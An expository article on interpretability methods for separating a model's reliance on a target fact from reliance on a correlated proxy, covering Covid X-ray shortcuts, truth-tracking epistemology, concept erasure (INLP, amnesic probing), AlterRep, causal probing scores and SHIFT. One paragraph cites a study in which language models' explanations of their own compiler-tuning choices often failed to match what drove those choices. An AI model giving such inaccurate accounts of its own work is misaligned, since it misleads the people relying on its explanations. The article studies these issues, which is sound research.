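# Separating truth-tracking features from correlated proxies by intervening on a model's internal variables

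## Why observation cannot separate a fact from a cue that always accompanies it

A neural network learns from examples in which a fact often appears together with an unrelated cue. The network can then give right answers by responding to the fact, the cue or a mixture of both, and nobody can tell which from the answers alone. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has methods for finding out. Some change numbers inside the network while it runs, and others change the input so that the fact and the cue disagree. Here, the *target fact* is what the answer ought to depend on, and a *proxy* is a different property that agrees with the target fact on all or most natural inputs.

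In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks using the published methods to see what they relied on. All the Covid-negative training images came from a single American hospital's repository of 112,120. The positive ones came from a public collection of 408, which its curators had gathered from journal figures and websites. Any systematic difference between the two collections was therefore also a difference between Covid-positive and Covid-negative images. Posture was one such difference, as the shoulders tended to touch the top edge of the positive images but sat slightly lower in the negative ones.

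DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in a Covid-negative X-ray into the top corners of the image without changing the lungs. The network's log odds of Covid rose by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by roughly 700. They also moved 1,000 random patches of the same size into those corners, and only 4 raised the score more. Swapping the letters that mark the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image lowered one image's score and raised the other's. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Even the remaining half was suspect, because the Spanish data contained the same difference in posture. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

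### Why a right answer of this kind falls short of knowledge

The loss of accuracy is one reason to distrust the classifier. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a hospital should distrust it even where it stays accurate, because trust also requires that users be in a position to know that the output is correct. Reliabilists disagree. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, so for them the shoulders matter only as far as they reduce accuracy. But high accuracy can be easy to achieve, since a detector that never reports a disease found in 2% of patients is right 98% of the time.

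*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gave two counterexamples to the view that a justified true belief is always knowledge, and philosophers have debated what else knowledge requires ever since. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he has ten coins too. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but those grounds are about Jones. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases. The stopped clock is another Gettier case. Someone looks at a clock that shows 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. The belief happens to be true, although the clock stopped long ago.

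Vandenburgh grants that the classifier differs from the clock in one respect. Reading clocks is a good method that runs into bad luck, whereas the classifier's method itself depends on luck. A closer comparison may be a court case over a bus crash in which the only evidence against a company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. That figure makes the company's guilt likely, but it has no connection with the particular crash.

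Two conditions try to say what is missing, and both concern what would have happened had things been different.

*Sensitivity* comes from Nozick (1981). A person's belief is sensitive if they would not hold it if it were false, given the same method of forming beliefs. Nozick also required that the person would hold the belief in similar situations where it is true. Together, these conditions require the belief to "track" the truth, which is why the theory is called truth-tracking.

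*Safety* starts from the belief instead of the fact. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it, so the person could not easily have been wrong. The belief about the clock fails both tests, because a minute later the person would still see 8:14 on the clock and wrongly believe it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), most epistemologists now reject the sensitivity condition, mainly because it implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless man deceived by a demon. The safety condition avoids this if such demons are a remote possibility, but it doesn't specify which possibilities count as "nearby".

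One objection to sensitivity also applies to neural networks. Suppose a driver in a county full of fake barns, unaware of the fakes, looks at the one real barn. Most people deny that he knows it is a barn. Saul Kripke added that the real barn is red and the fakes are all green. The driver's belief that he sees a *red* barn then passes the sensitivity test, because if no red barn were there, he would have seen something green and not formed the belief. It passes only because the colour happens to accompany being real. A network that responds only to a proxy can pass in the same way if the proxy changes along with the fact, so the test can distinguish the two only when the fact changes and the proxy stays fixed.

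Vandenburgh recommends testing a network on inputs that keep the irrelevant feature and drop the relevant one. If a network correctly identifies a gull in front of water, for example, the test is to show it a warbler in front of the same water. If it still labels the bird a gull, its correct answer about the first picture was unsafe.

### Two weights and four cells

A network small enough to fit on one line shows exactly where observation fails. Let *f* stand for the target fact and *c* for the cue that serves as its proxy, each +1 when present and −1 when absent. The network holds both numbers and computes the score

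*a·f + b·c*,

and it answers yes if the score is positive. On every natural input *f* and *c* are equal, so the score is simply (*a* + *b*)·*f*. Natural inputs therefore reveal the sum of the weights and nothing about how it divides between them. With weights (1, 0) the network depends on the fact alone, with (0, 1) on the cue alone, and with (0.5, 0.5) on both equally. All three score +1 when fact and cue are present and −1 when they are absent.

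If a researcher sets *f* = +1 and *c* = −1 inside the network, the score becomes *a* − *b*. This is +1 for the network that depends on the fact, −1 for the one that depends on the cue, and 0 for the mixture. Since *a* + *b* is known to be 1, this score determines both weights. The table gives the scores of the three networks in the order (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5).

| | Cue present (*c* = +1) | Cue absent (*c* = −1) |
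|---|---|---|
| **Fact present (*f* = +1)** | natural inputs: +1, +1, +1 | no natural inputs: +1, −1, 0 |
| **Fact absent (*f* = −1)** | no natural inputs: −1, +1, 0 | natural inputs: −1, −1, −1 |

The three networks differ only in the two cells that natural inputs never fill, where the fact or the cue appears without the other. A billion more natural inputs would not help, because each would fall in a cell where the networks agree. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that such shortcuts are not limited to Covid and that more data does not necessarily remove them. It helps to add inputs that fill the empty cells, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they raised the shoulders in a healthy patient's image, so that the cue was present without the fact. Careful collection can also fill these cells in advance. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic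 shortcuts* reports shortcuts from image sharpness and contrast in an open Covid dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none of these in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

Most real correlations are slightly imperfect, so a few inputs have the fact without the cue or the cue without the fact. If the two disagree on 1 input in 100, a network that relies only on the cue is still right 99% of the time. In a test of 1,000 inputs, only about 10 can reveal that it relies on the cue, and they barely affect its average accuracy.

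A system's explanation of why its answer is right is weak evidence about what produced that answer, even when the explanation is fluent. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models tuned a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, and explained their choices. The choices succeeded more often than the explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In a second task, where the models could observe more of what was happening, the explanations were right more often than the choices succeeded, by 30 points.

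A network can also give the cue some weight without ever going wrong. Vandenburgh describes one that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant *y*, which is 0 or 1. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if *z* exceeds 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0; when *x* is 1, *z* is 1 if *y* is 0 and 1.3 if *y* is 1. The answer is right for all four combinations of *x* and *y*, so every belief that rests on it is safe. A cue can therefore affect an internal variable without affecting the final answer, and a researcher has to say which of the two a test concerns.

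### Reading and changing a network's internal state

For each input, a real network computes long lists of numbers, one layer after another, and none of the numbers is labelled *f* or *c*. An *activation* is the list at one layer and one position in the input, such as a particular word of a sentence. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person would name. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that many researchers suppose instead that networks encode properties as *directions*. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space along which a property appears to vary.

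To find a direction, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. They train it on correctly labeled activations, then test it on new inputs. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property. The network may not use that information, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probing as setting an upper bound on what a network could use.

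If the fact and the cue agree on every training input, a probe for the fact and a probe for the cue have identical labels, so training produces the same probe for both. In the small network above, the activation is the pair (*f*, *c*). A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights puts equal weight on both numbers, whichever one the network later uses.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, many of which people can interpret. It needs no labels, so it can reveal a proxy that nobody had thought to look for. However, the same activations yield more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true list. Two properties that always occur together may well end up as a single feature, since that keeps fewer features active.

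Researchers read a model's activations, and they also change them in four main ways to see how the output responds. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 1), and the first is its component along the direction for the target fact.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | (3, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (*concept removal*) | erases the value along the direction | (0, 1) |
| Replacement (*counterfactual intervention*) | writes in a different value, here −3 | (−3, 1) |
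| Copying from another run (*interchange intervention*) | takes the value from a run on another input, whose activation was (−4, 5) | (−4, 1) |
| *Steering* | adds or subtracts a chosen amount of the direction, here subtracting 5 | (−2, 1) |

Removal can show that the output depends on the property, because performance should fall without it. Replacement allows a sharper prediction. If the activation now encodes the opposite value, the output should change to the answer that matches that value, which a merely damaged network is unlikely to produce. Copying is a form of replacement with the advantage that the network computed the new value itself, and there is an exact formula for which part to swap. Steering pushes the activation along the direction without setting its final value, so the result depends on the size of the push.

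All four methods rely on a change along one direction leaving other properties alone, and often it does not. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the fact's direction is (1, 0), and the cue's direction is (0.8, 0.6), which partly overlaps with the fact's. The cue's reading starts at 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if the researcher removes the fact, and to −1.8 if the researcher replaces the fact's value with −3. The replacement was meant to change only the fact, but it also reverses the cue, so either could be responsible if the model's answer changes.

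Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires a proper intervention to leave the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. No one can train a probe for every property, so Harding advises testing many of them, which takes little effort, and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. Copying an activation from another run also assumes that the other run represented its own input correctly and differs from the first in nothing else that matters. An intervention may also push the activation far from its normal values, where the network can behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the fact.

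### Three questions about one answer

If a model's answer comes from the target fact, the fact affects the input, the input sets an internal variable, and the variable affects the answer. A researcher can ask whether an internal variable tracks the fact, whether the answer depends on that variable, and whether the whole chain from fact to answer holds. Harding's framework draws a similar distinction between the information a variable carries and the model's use of it.

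An internal intervention tests only whether the answer uses the variable, because the researcher sets the variable by hand and the input no longer determines it. Nozick described the same gap in human belief, where the intermediate links that lead from a fact to a belief can all be in place and produce the belief without the fact. If someone reverses a direction in the X-ray network and the diagnosis reverses, that direction drives the diagnosis, but it may still encode the position of the shoulders.

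Testing the whole chain requires a *counterfactual input pair*, which is two inputs that differ in either the target fact or the proxy and, as far as possible, in nothing else. The network's answer should change when only the fact differs and stay the same when only the proxy differs. The picture with raised shoulders and its original differ only in the proxy, and the network failed on them. Comparing answers doesn't locate an internal variable that follows the fact, but reading a variable on both inputs tests whether it does. A *truth-tracking feature* is a variable that changes when the target fact changes and stays the same when only the proxy changes.

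A network can encode a fact without using it to produce its answer. The small network with weights (0, 1) holds *f* in its activation, where a probe trained on all four cells would read it without error, but the network's answer does not depend on *f*. This is why critics of lie detectors for language models, whose argument Williams and colleagues recount, will not call a state a belief merely because it carries information about what is true; the system must also use that information. Intervention can also make a variable look unused when the network normally relies on it, because a back-up route may restore the answer after a researcher disables the main one.

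Pairs of inputs that differ in only one property are hard to make. Harding points out that such pairs of sentences are easy to write only in simple settings, such as swapping one pronoun for another. X-ray pairs are even harder to make, because nobody can give a patient Covid and change nothing else in the image. Pasting a shoulder into an X-ray also leaves seams, so DeGrave and colleagues needed 1,000 random patches for comparison.

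### When the network stores one merged variable

So far the network has kept fact and cue as two variables, however entangled. Training on data in which they always agree puts no pressure on it to do so, since one number serves as well as two. Suppose the early layers compute

*m* = 0.5*f* + 0.5*c*

and pass on only *m*. On natural inputs *m* is +1 or −1, and the answers are perfect.

An internal intervention can set *m* to any value and change the answer accordingly, but no value of *m* distinguishes "fact present, cue absent" from "fact absent, cue present", because both give 0. Input pairs do not separate them either, since changing only the fact lowers *m* from 1 to 0, and so does changing only the cue. The pairs show that the answer depends on both, but they cannot identify the part of the internal state that represents only the fact, because no such part exists. If a researcher cannot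 intervene on either property without disturbing the other, Harding allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the network represents.

This verdict is difficult to reach in practice. A network that keeps *f* and *c* separate and weights them equally gives the same scores in all four cells as one that stores only *m*. The only difference is that some intervention on the first network changes *f* without changing *c*. If a researcher cannot find that intervention, the variables may be merged, or the method may be too imprecise. There are formal results on when a method can recover correlated concepts, but they rely on assumptions that real networks may not meet. If the variables have merged, only further training on inputs from the two empty cells can give the network a separate variable for the fact.

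## The subject and the nearest noun in verb agreement

In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb is singular because "boy" is singular, and it would stay singular if "keys" became "key". The subject's number is the target fact, and the nearest noun's number is a proxy that matches it in most English sentences, often because the nearest noun is the subject.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to compare ways of changing what an activation encodes. It tests BERT, a Google language model that fills in blanked-out words, on 305,000 sentences from Wikipedia. In about 50,000 of them, a noun that isn't the subject stands right before the verb, and it has the same number as the subject 70% of the time. Copying its number would give the wrong verb in the other 15,000, so a model that relied on the nearest noun alone could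 reach 95% accuracy at most. BERT reached 98.6%, so it must make some use of the subject, but it may still give the proxy some weight. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models still struggle with agreement in complex sentences, perhaps because they have learned surface patterns and no general rule.

A researcher can test what BERT relies on by erasing the subject's number from its activations, which was the earlier method, or by replacing it with the opposite number.

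### Erasing a property

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) in *Null It Out*. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. Such a probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so its weights define a direction *w*.
2. Subtract from every activation *x* its component along that direction, which leaves *x* − (*w·x* / *w·w*) *w*. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input.
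3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, because other directions usually carry some of the same information. Delete its direction too.
4. Stop when no new probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

The result protects only against linear probes. In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network was still 85% accurate.

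INLP can also delete more directions than it needs to. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) presents R-LACE, which fixes the number of directions in advance. It alternates between adjusting a linear predictor to reduce its error and adjusting the choice of deleted directions to increase that error. INLP optimizes only the predictor, then deletes the direction that predicts the property best, although deleting a different one might hurt prediction more. When the property is a quantity and the predictor is a linear regression, deleting the right direction is enough to make the activations useless to the regression, but INLP generally deletes a different one first.

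### Amnesic probing

Researchers had often taken a successful probe for a property as a sign that the model used it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a stricter test, which erases the property with INLP and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. When they erased fine-grained parts of speech from BERT's last layer, its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 12%. Erasing the information about where phrases begin did not lower its accuracy, although a probe could recover that information with 85% accuracy. BERT therefore encoded phrase boundaries at that layer without using them there.

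Any large deletion damages a network, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy fell to 7% when INLP deleted 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions. It fell to 12% when they deleted 738 random directions, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar. In a second control, they gave the model the erased property back as an explicit label and retrained the later layers. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the loss.

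Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments, and INLP failed the first control in two of them because random deletion did more damage. They then tried two methods that remove less from the activations. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, which runs from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that erases all linear information about a property in one step. For fine-grained parts of speech, mean projection needed to delete only 45 directions. This reduced accuracy to 65%, while deleting 45 random directions made almost no difference. BERT therefore did use parts of speech, but much less than the INLP results had suggested.

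### Why a probe for one property also reads the other

Random directions are a weak control when the worry is a specific correlated property. Deleting the subject's number by mistake would do far more harm than deleting a random direction, so the experiment would still pass.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such mistakes are to be expected. Standard training favours the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Suppose an activation consists of the subject's number *s* and the nearest noun's number *n*, each +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and that the examples closest to the boundary are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The boundary of a probe for *n* is 1 away from each example if the probe ignores *s*, but 1.41 away if it weights both equally, so training leads the probe to give some weight to *s*. Kumar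 and colleagues prove that this happens even when *n* alone would give the probe perfect accuracy.

Now suppose that a model reads only *s*, so the nearest noun has no effect on its verbs. A researcher who doesn't know this trains a probe for *n*, gets the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8), and deletes it. The number in the first position changes from *s* to 0.64*s* − 0.48*n*. For a singular subject, it was always 1, but now it is 0.16 if the nearest noun is singular and 1.12 if it is plural. The removal has made the model sensitive to the cue that the researcher meant to erase. What remains of the activation still predicts *n* if the two numbers usually agree, so INLP runs a second round. This deletes everything, leaving the model no information for choosing the verb. Amnesic probing would then lead the researcher to conclude that the model had relied on the nearest noun.

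Kumar and colleagues found both effects in trained classifiers. They trained a classifier only on examples in which a cue had a single value, so that it would ignore the cue, and then used INLP to remove that cue. One such classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the cue was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero level of correlation they tried between contradiction and negation, but not at zero. Another detected number words such as "fifteen", and the cue was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples and INLP stopped as accuracy began to drop, changing only the length cue still moved the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points.

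A more precise method of erasure doesn't solve this. If the subject's number helps predict the nearest noun's number, an activation that keeps the first intact also keeps linear information about the second. Completely erasing the nearest noun's number must therefore alter how the subject's number is represented. Erasing the subject's number has the same effect on the nearest noun's, and the problem arises for any pair of correlated properties, including those involving the truth directions in later sections.

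### Replacing a property

Kumar and colleagues conjectured that every probe-based method would fail in similar ways. Canby and colleagues replied that the evidence covered only removal, and that replacement might do better.

AlterRep, from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* by Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), starts with the directions that INLP finds. It changes only the activation's components along those directions, giving each component the sign that matches the desired value. If positive means singular and the components are 3 and −0.5, a change to plural turns them into −3 and −0.5. A multiplier sets the strength of the edit.

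Ravfogel and colleagues studied verb agreement in sentences like "the skater the officers love is happy". A model has to recognise that "is" lies outside the clause "the officers love", or it may match the verb to "officers". The researchers edited BERT's activations at that verb to encode that it lay inside the clause. In the middle layers, this edit made the wrong verb form more likely, as English grammar predicts for a verb inside the clause. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but BERT used it in this way only in the middle layers.

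Gradient-based edits don't need a linear probe. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, train a probe, freeze it, and adjust the activation in small steps until the probe gives the desired answer. If the probe's answer changes and the model's does not, the probe has probably picked up something that the model doesn't use. Canby and colleagues tested three versions. FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes many small ones, and AutoAttack combines several search procedures. All three limit how much any number in the activation can change.

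### Scoring the interventions

Canby and colleagues evaluated each edit with separate *validation probes*, one for the subject's grammatical number and one for the nearest noun's. They trained these probes on data not used for the interventions, taking a subset in which the two properties were statistically independent so that neither probe could improve its accuracy by detecting the other property. They trained the probes that guided the interventions on data with the natural correlation, as would happen in ordinary use.

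*Completeness* measures how well the edit did what it was meant to do. For a replacement, it is the probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value. If the researcher changes singular to plural and the probe then assigns plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For a removal, the probe should assign 0.5 to both singular and plural, and completeness is 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the probability of singular. If the probe still assigns 0.9 to one value, completeness is only 0.2.

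*Selectivity* measures how well the edit left the other property alone. To calculate it, divide the change in the nearest-noun probe's output by the largest change possible, then subtract the result from 1. If the probability of singular falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has moved 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75.

*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness (*C*) and selectivity (*S*), 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*). Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.64, a little below their ordinary average of 0.7. The difference matters most when one score is much higher than the other. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so its ordinary average is about 0.5 but its reliability is near 0.

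The table shows the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient-based replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient-based replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient-based replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
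| INLP | removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, with the best results overall in layer 4, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. INLP and AlterRep used the same probes, so the gap between them comes from how each uses the probes' directions.

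The methods rank differently if the main goal is to separate a fact from its proxy. Removal disturbed the nearest noun's number slightly less than AlterRep did and much less than the gradient-based edits did, partly because it changed little overall. Still, the gradient-based edits shifted the proxy heavily along with the fact, which a reliability score alone doesn't show.

Canby and colleagues also fed the edited activations to BERT's output layer. At most strengths of AlterRep, accuracy fell by almost 100 percentage points, so BERT chose the wrong verb nearly every time. Edits that merely damaged the activations would have left it right about half the time. The gradient-based edits lowered accuracy as much only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were even less selective. In general, more reliable edits had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. Canby and colleagues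 take this as support for their measure, but that holds only if BERT uses the subject's number.

### How far to trust the validation probes

Removal may score low partly because of how completeness is measured. INLP's 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83 on average, though not necessarily the correct one. The probe was never trained on erased activations, so nothing in its training would make it output 0.5 for them. Canby and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Changing "boy" to plural gives "boys", but no English noun lacks number, so no real sentence produces the activation that removal aims for.

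It is also unclear what a noun's representation should look like once its number is erased. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Pythia-70M, a small language model. Features for singular nouns and verbs worked less well than the plural ones, which suggests that the model marks plural and leaves singular unmarked. In such a model, erasing the number of "boys" would make it singular.

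The selectivity scores depend on the weaker of the two probes. It identified the nearest noun's number with 88.4% accuracy on the test set, only a little better than the 81.5% it would get by always answering "singular". The probe for the subject's number reached 99.4%.

A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the model. Davies and Khakzar (2024) raise this concern in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. The validation probes in the table were nonlinear, and Canby and colleagues checked them against linear ones. With linear probes, the removal methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, as one would expect for methods that erase only linear information, but the methods ranked in the same order.

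A harder problem is that the validation data separate the subject's number only from that of the nearest noun. In the last layer, BERT's representation at the position of the missing verb nearly determines which verb it will predict, and that verb agrees with the subject in 98.6% of sentences. A probe for the subject's number could just as well be detecting the predicted verb's number. If so, AlterRep reversed BERT's prediction but shows little about what the prediction was based on.

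### Results on other models

Experiments on a newer model strengthen this suspicion. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same three scores to the last layers of Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They proposed an edit that uses no probe and pushes the activation in whatever direction makes the other verb form more likely. On the Wikipedia sentences, it scored 0.94 for completeness and 0.81 for selectivity in Llama, so an edit aimed only at the verb was enough to change the validation probe's output for the subject. Its reliability of 0.87 was the highest of the methods tested, but because the edit changes the verb by design, a changed verb cannot show that the model relied on the subject.

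Among the replacement methods, AlterRep was again more reliable than the gradient-based edits in Llama, scoring 0.77 against 0.42 for FGSM and 0.47 for PGD. In Pythia, however, it scored 0.49, below FGSM's 0.61. Khorasani and colleagues did not test removal, so the main finding from BERT, that removal is far less reliable than replacement, has not yet been replicated in a larger model.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends replacement to six models with up to 32 billion parameters, reflecting the activation across a single axis. Its prompts pair each subject with a noun of the opposite grammatical number, as in "the key to the cabinets". A model that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun will get them wrong, so the prompts expose this error. But they don't help distinguish the subject's number from the nearest noun's number inside the model, because the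 two are always opposite and each can be predicted from the other.

The cleanest separation comes from a much smaller network. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a two-layer model learned agreement from template sentences with zero to three distracting nouns before the verb. Its accuracy stayed above 99% regardless of the number of distracting nouns, so it did not depend on the nearest noun. The experimenters then blocked the one connection through which the second layer passes information from the subject to the verb. In three of four training runs, accuracy fell to about 50%. In the fourth, blocking the connection was not enough because some of the information about the subject passed through the first layer.

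## Profession and gender in biographies

In the Wikipedia sentences, the subject and the nearest noun sometimes differed in number, so the data contained some evidence about which one determines the verb's form. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed all evidence of this kind from their training data. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels didn't show whether the researchers intended the classifier to learn profession, the target, or gender, the proxy. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

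The erasure methods from the previous section don't help here, because a probe for gender would be the same as a probe for profession.

### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues proposed a method called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, by training a linear classifier on each model's activations. SHIFT then has four steps:

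1. **Find the SAE features that matter.** For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's error would change if the feature were zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the estimate uses the rate at which the error changes with the feature's activation. If the activation is 2 and each unit of it lowers the error by 0.3, setting it to zero should raise the error by about 0.6. The rate can vary along the way, so the researchers averaged it over ten points between zero and the actual value. This picked out 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
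2. **Judge each one.** A person looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and at the words it makes more likely, then decides whether it has anything to do with the task. One feature promoted female-associated words in biographies of women, so it was irrelevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant.
3. **Switch off the irrelevant features** by setting them to zero whenever the model runs.
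4. **Retrain, if necessary.** Train the linear classifier again on the same biased biographies, using activations from the edited model.

The data determine only which features affect the answer, and these include features for both gender and profession. A person who knows what the classifier is for must choose between them. Someone who wanted a gender classifier could make one from the same biographies and the same list of features by switching off the profession features.

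The person does see some extra data, because the passages in step 2 come from a large general collection of unlabelled text. Many women in that collection are not nurses, which makes it easier to see that a feature responds to "she" and not to nursing. A person might also recognise such a feature from the biased biographies alone.

### Results on balanced data

The table shows how often each classifier's answer matched the person's profession, and how often it matched the profession that went with the person's gender in training. A classifier that relied only on gender would score 50% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

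| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| After SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| After SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Because the four groups are equally large, the first row implies that the biased Pythia classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

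With retraining, SHIFT matched the classifiers trained on balanced data. Retraining is also a demanding test of whether SHIFT removed the gender information, because gender still predicts every label in the biased set. If the edited activations had kept much of that information, the new classifier would probably have used it again.

Switching features off brought 26.6 of the 31.2 points gained in Pythia, but only 8.3 of the 27.3 points gained in Gemma, where retraining brought the rest. Before retraining, the Gemma classifier was right about only half of the people in its worst group. An earlier draft, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which did not include Gemma, reported the same numbers for Pythia and credited most of the improvement to switching features off.

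Switching off the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Marks and colleagues also tried switching off individual neurons (the raw numbers in the activations), using the balanced labels to find those most responsible for gender. This gave 75.5% in Pythia and 65.1% in Gemma, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped with profession. Using the balanced labels to choose SAE features gave 88.5% and 80.8%. Choosing features by human judgement, without the labels, did just as well in Pythia and a little worse in Gemma.

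Concept bottleneck probing, an alternative to SHIFT that needs no SAE, trains a classifier whose only inputs are scores for how closely an activation matches each concept on a list. It reached 83.3% accuracy in Pythia and 90.2% in Gemma, so SHIFT did better in Gemma only after retraining.

### Ten features and a list of words

A later reanalysis of the Pythia experiment showed that the task is much easier than it looks. Ten of the 55 features that SHIFT switched off come right after the word embeddings, before the model combines each word with its neighbours. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% for all 55. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% accuracy overall but 58.5% in the worst group, compared with 72.3% in the worst group when only the ten were switched off.

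The reanalysis then edited the text instead of the model, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a classifier on what remained. On balanced data, the classifier reached 93.7% using activations from the model's first layer, slightly more than SHIFT with retraining, but only 86.5% using activations from the fourth layer, which SHIFT had used. A classifier using only the word embeddings of another model reached 92.7%.

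A few words carry most of the information about gender in these biographies. An SAE whose features detected only single words could pass the test, so passing doesn't show that SHIFT can separate properties that a model has to infer from a whole passage.

SHIFT removed the classifier's dependence on gender, and retraining didn't bring it back, so the reanalysis doesn't show that SHIFT failed. SHIFT can also reveal a cue that nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing what to delete. But SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The 45 later features helped on their own, and the SAEs for Gemma didn't cover the word embeddings, which is weak evidence that SHIFT does more than delete words. However, the early layers just after the embeddings probably carry much the same information.

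### An automatic score and its problems

If an SAE keeps gender and profession in separate features, switching off a few gender features should repair a biased classifier. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses this idea to measure the quality of SAEs, without aiming to improve concept removal itself. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made it one of eight measures in a standard test suite, which also scores SAEs on facts about cities. They call it *spurious correlation removal* (SCR):

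SCR = (*A*<sub>edited</sub> − *A*<sub>biased</sub>) / (*A*<sub>balanced</sub> − *A*<sub>biased</sub>)

The *A* terms are accuracies on balanced data for the biased classifier after the edit, the same classifier before the edit, and a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means the edit left accuracy unchanged, and a score of 1 means it raised accuracy to that of the classifier trained on balanced data. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score 0.86 in Pythia and 0.30 in Gemma.

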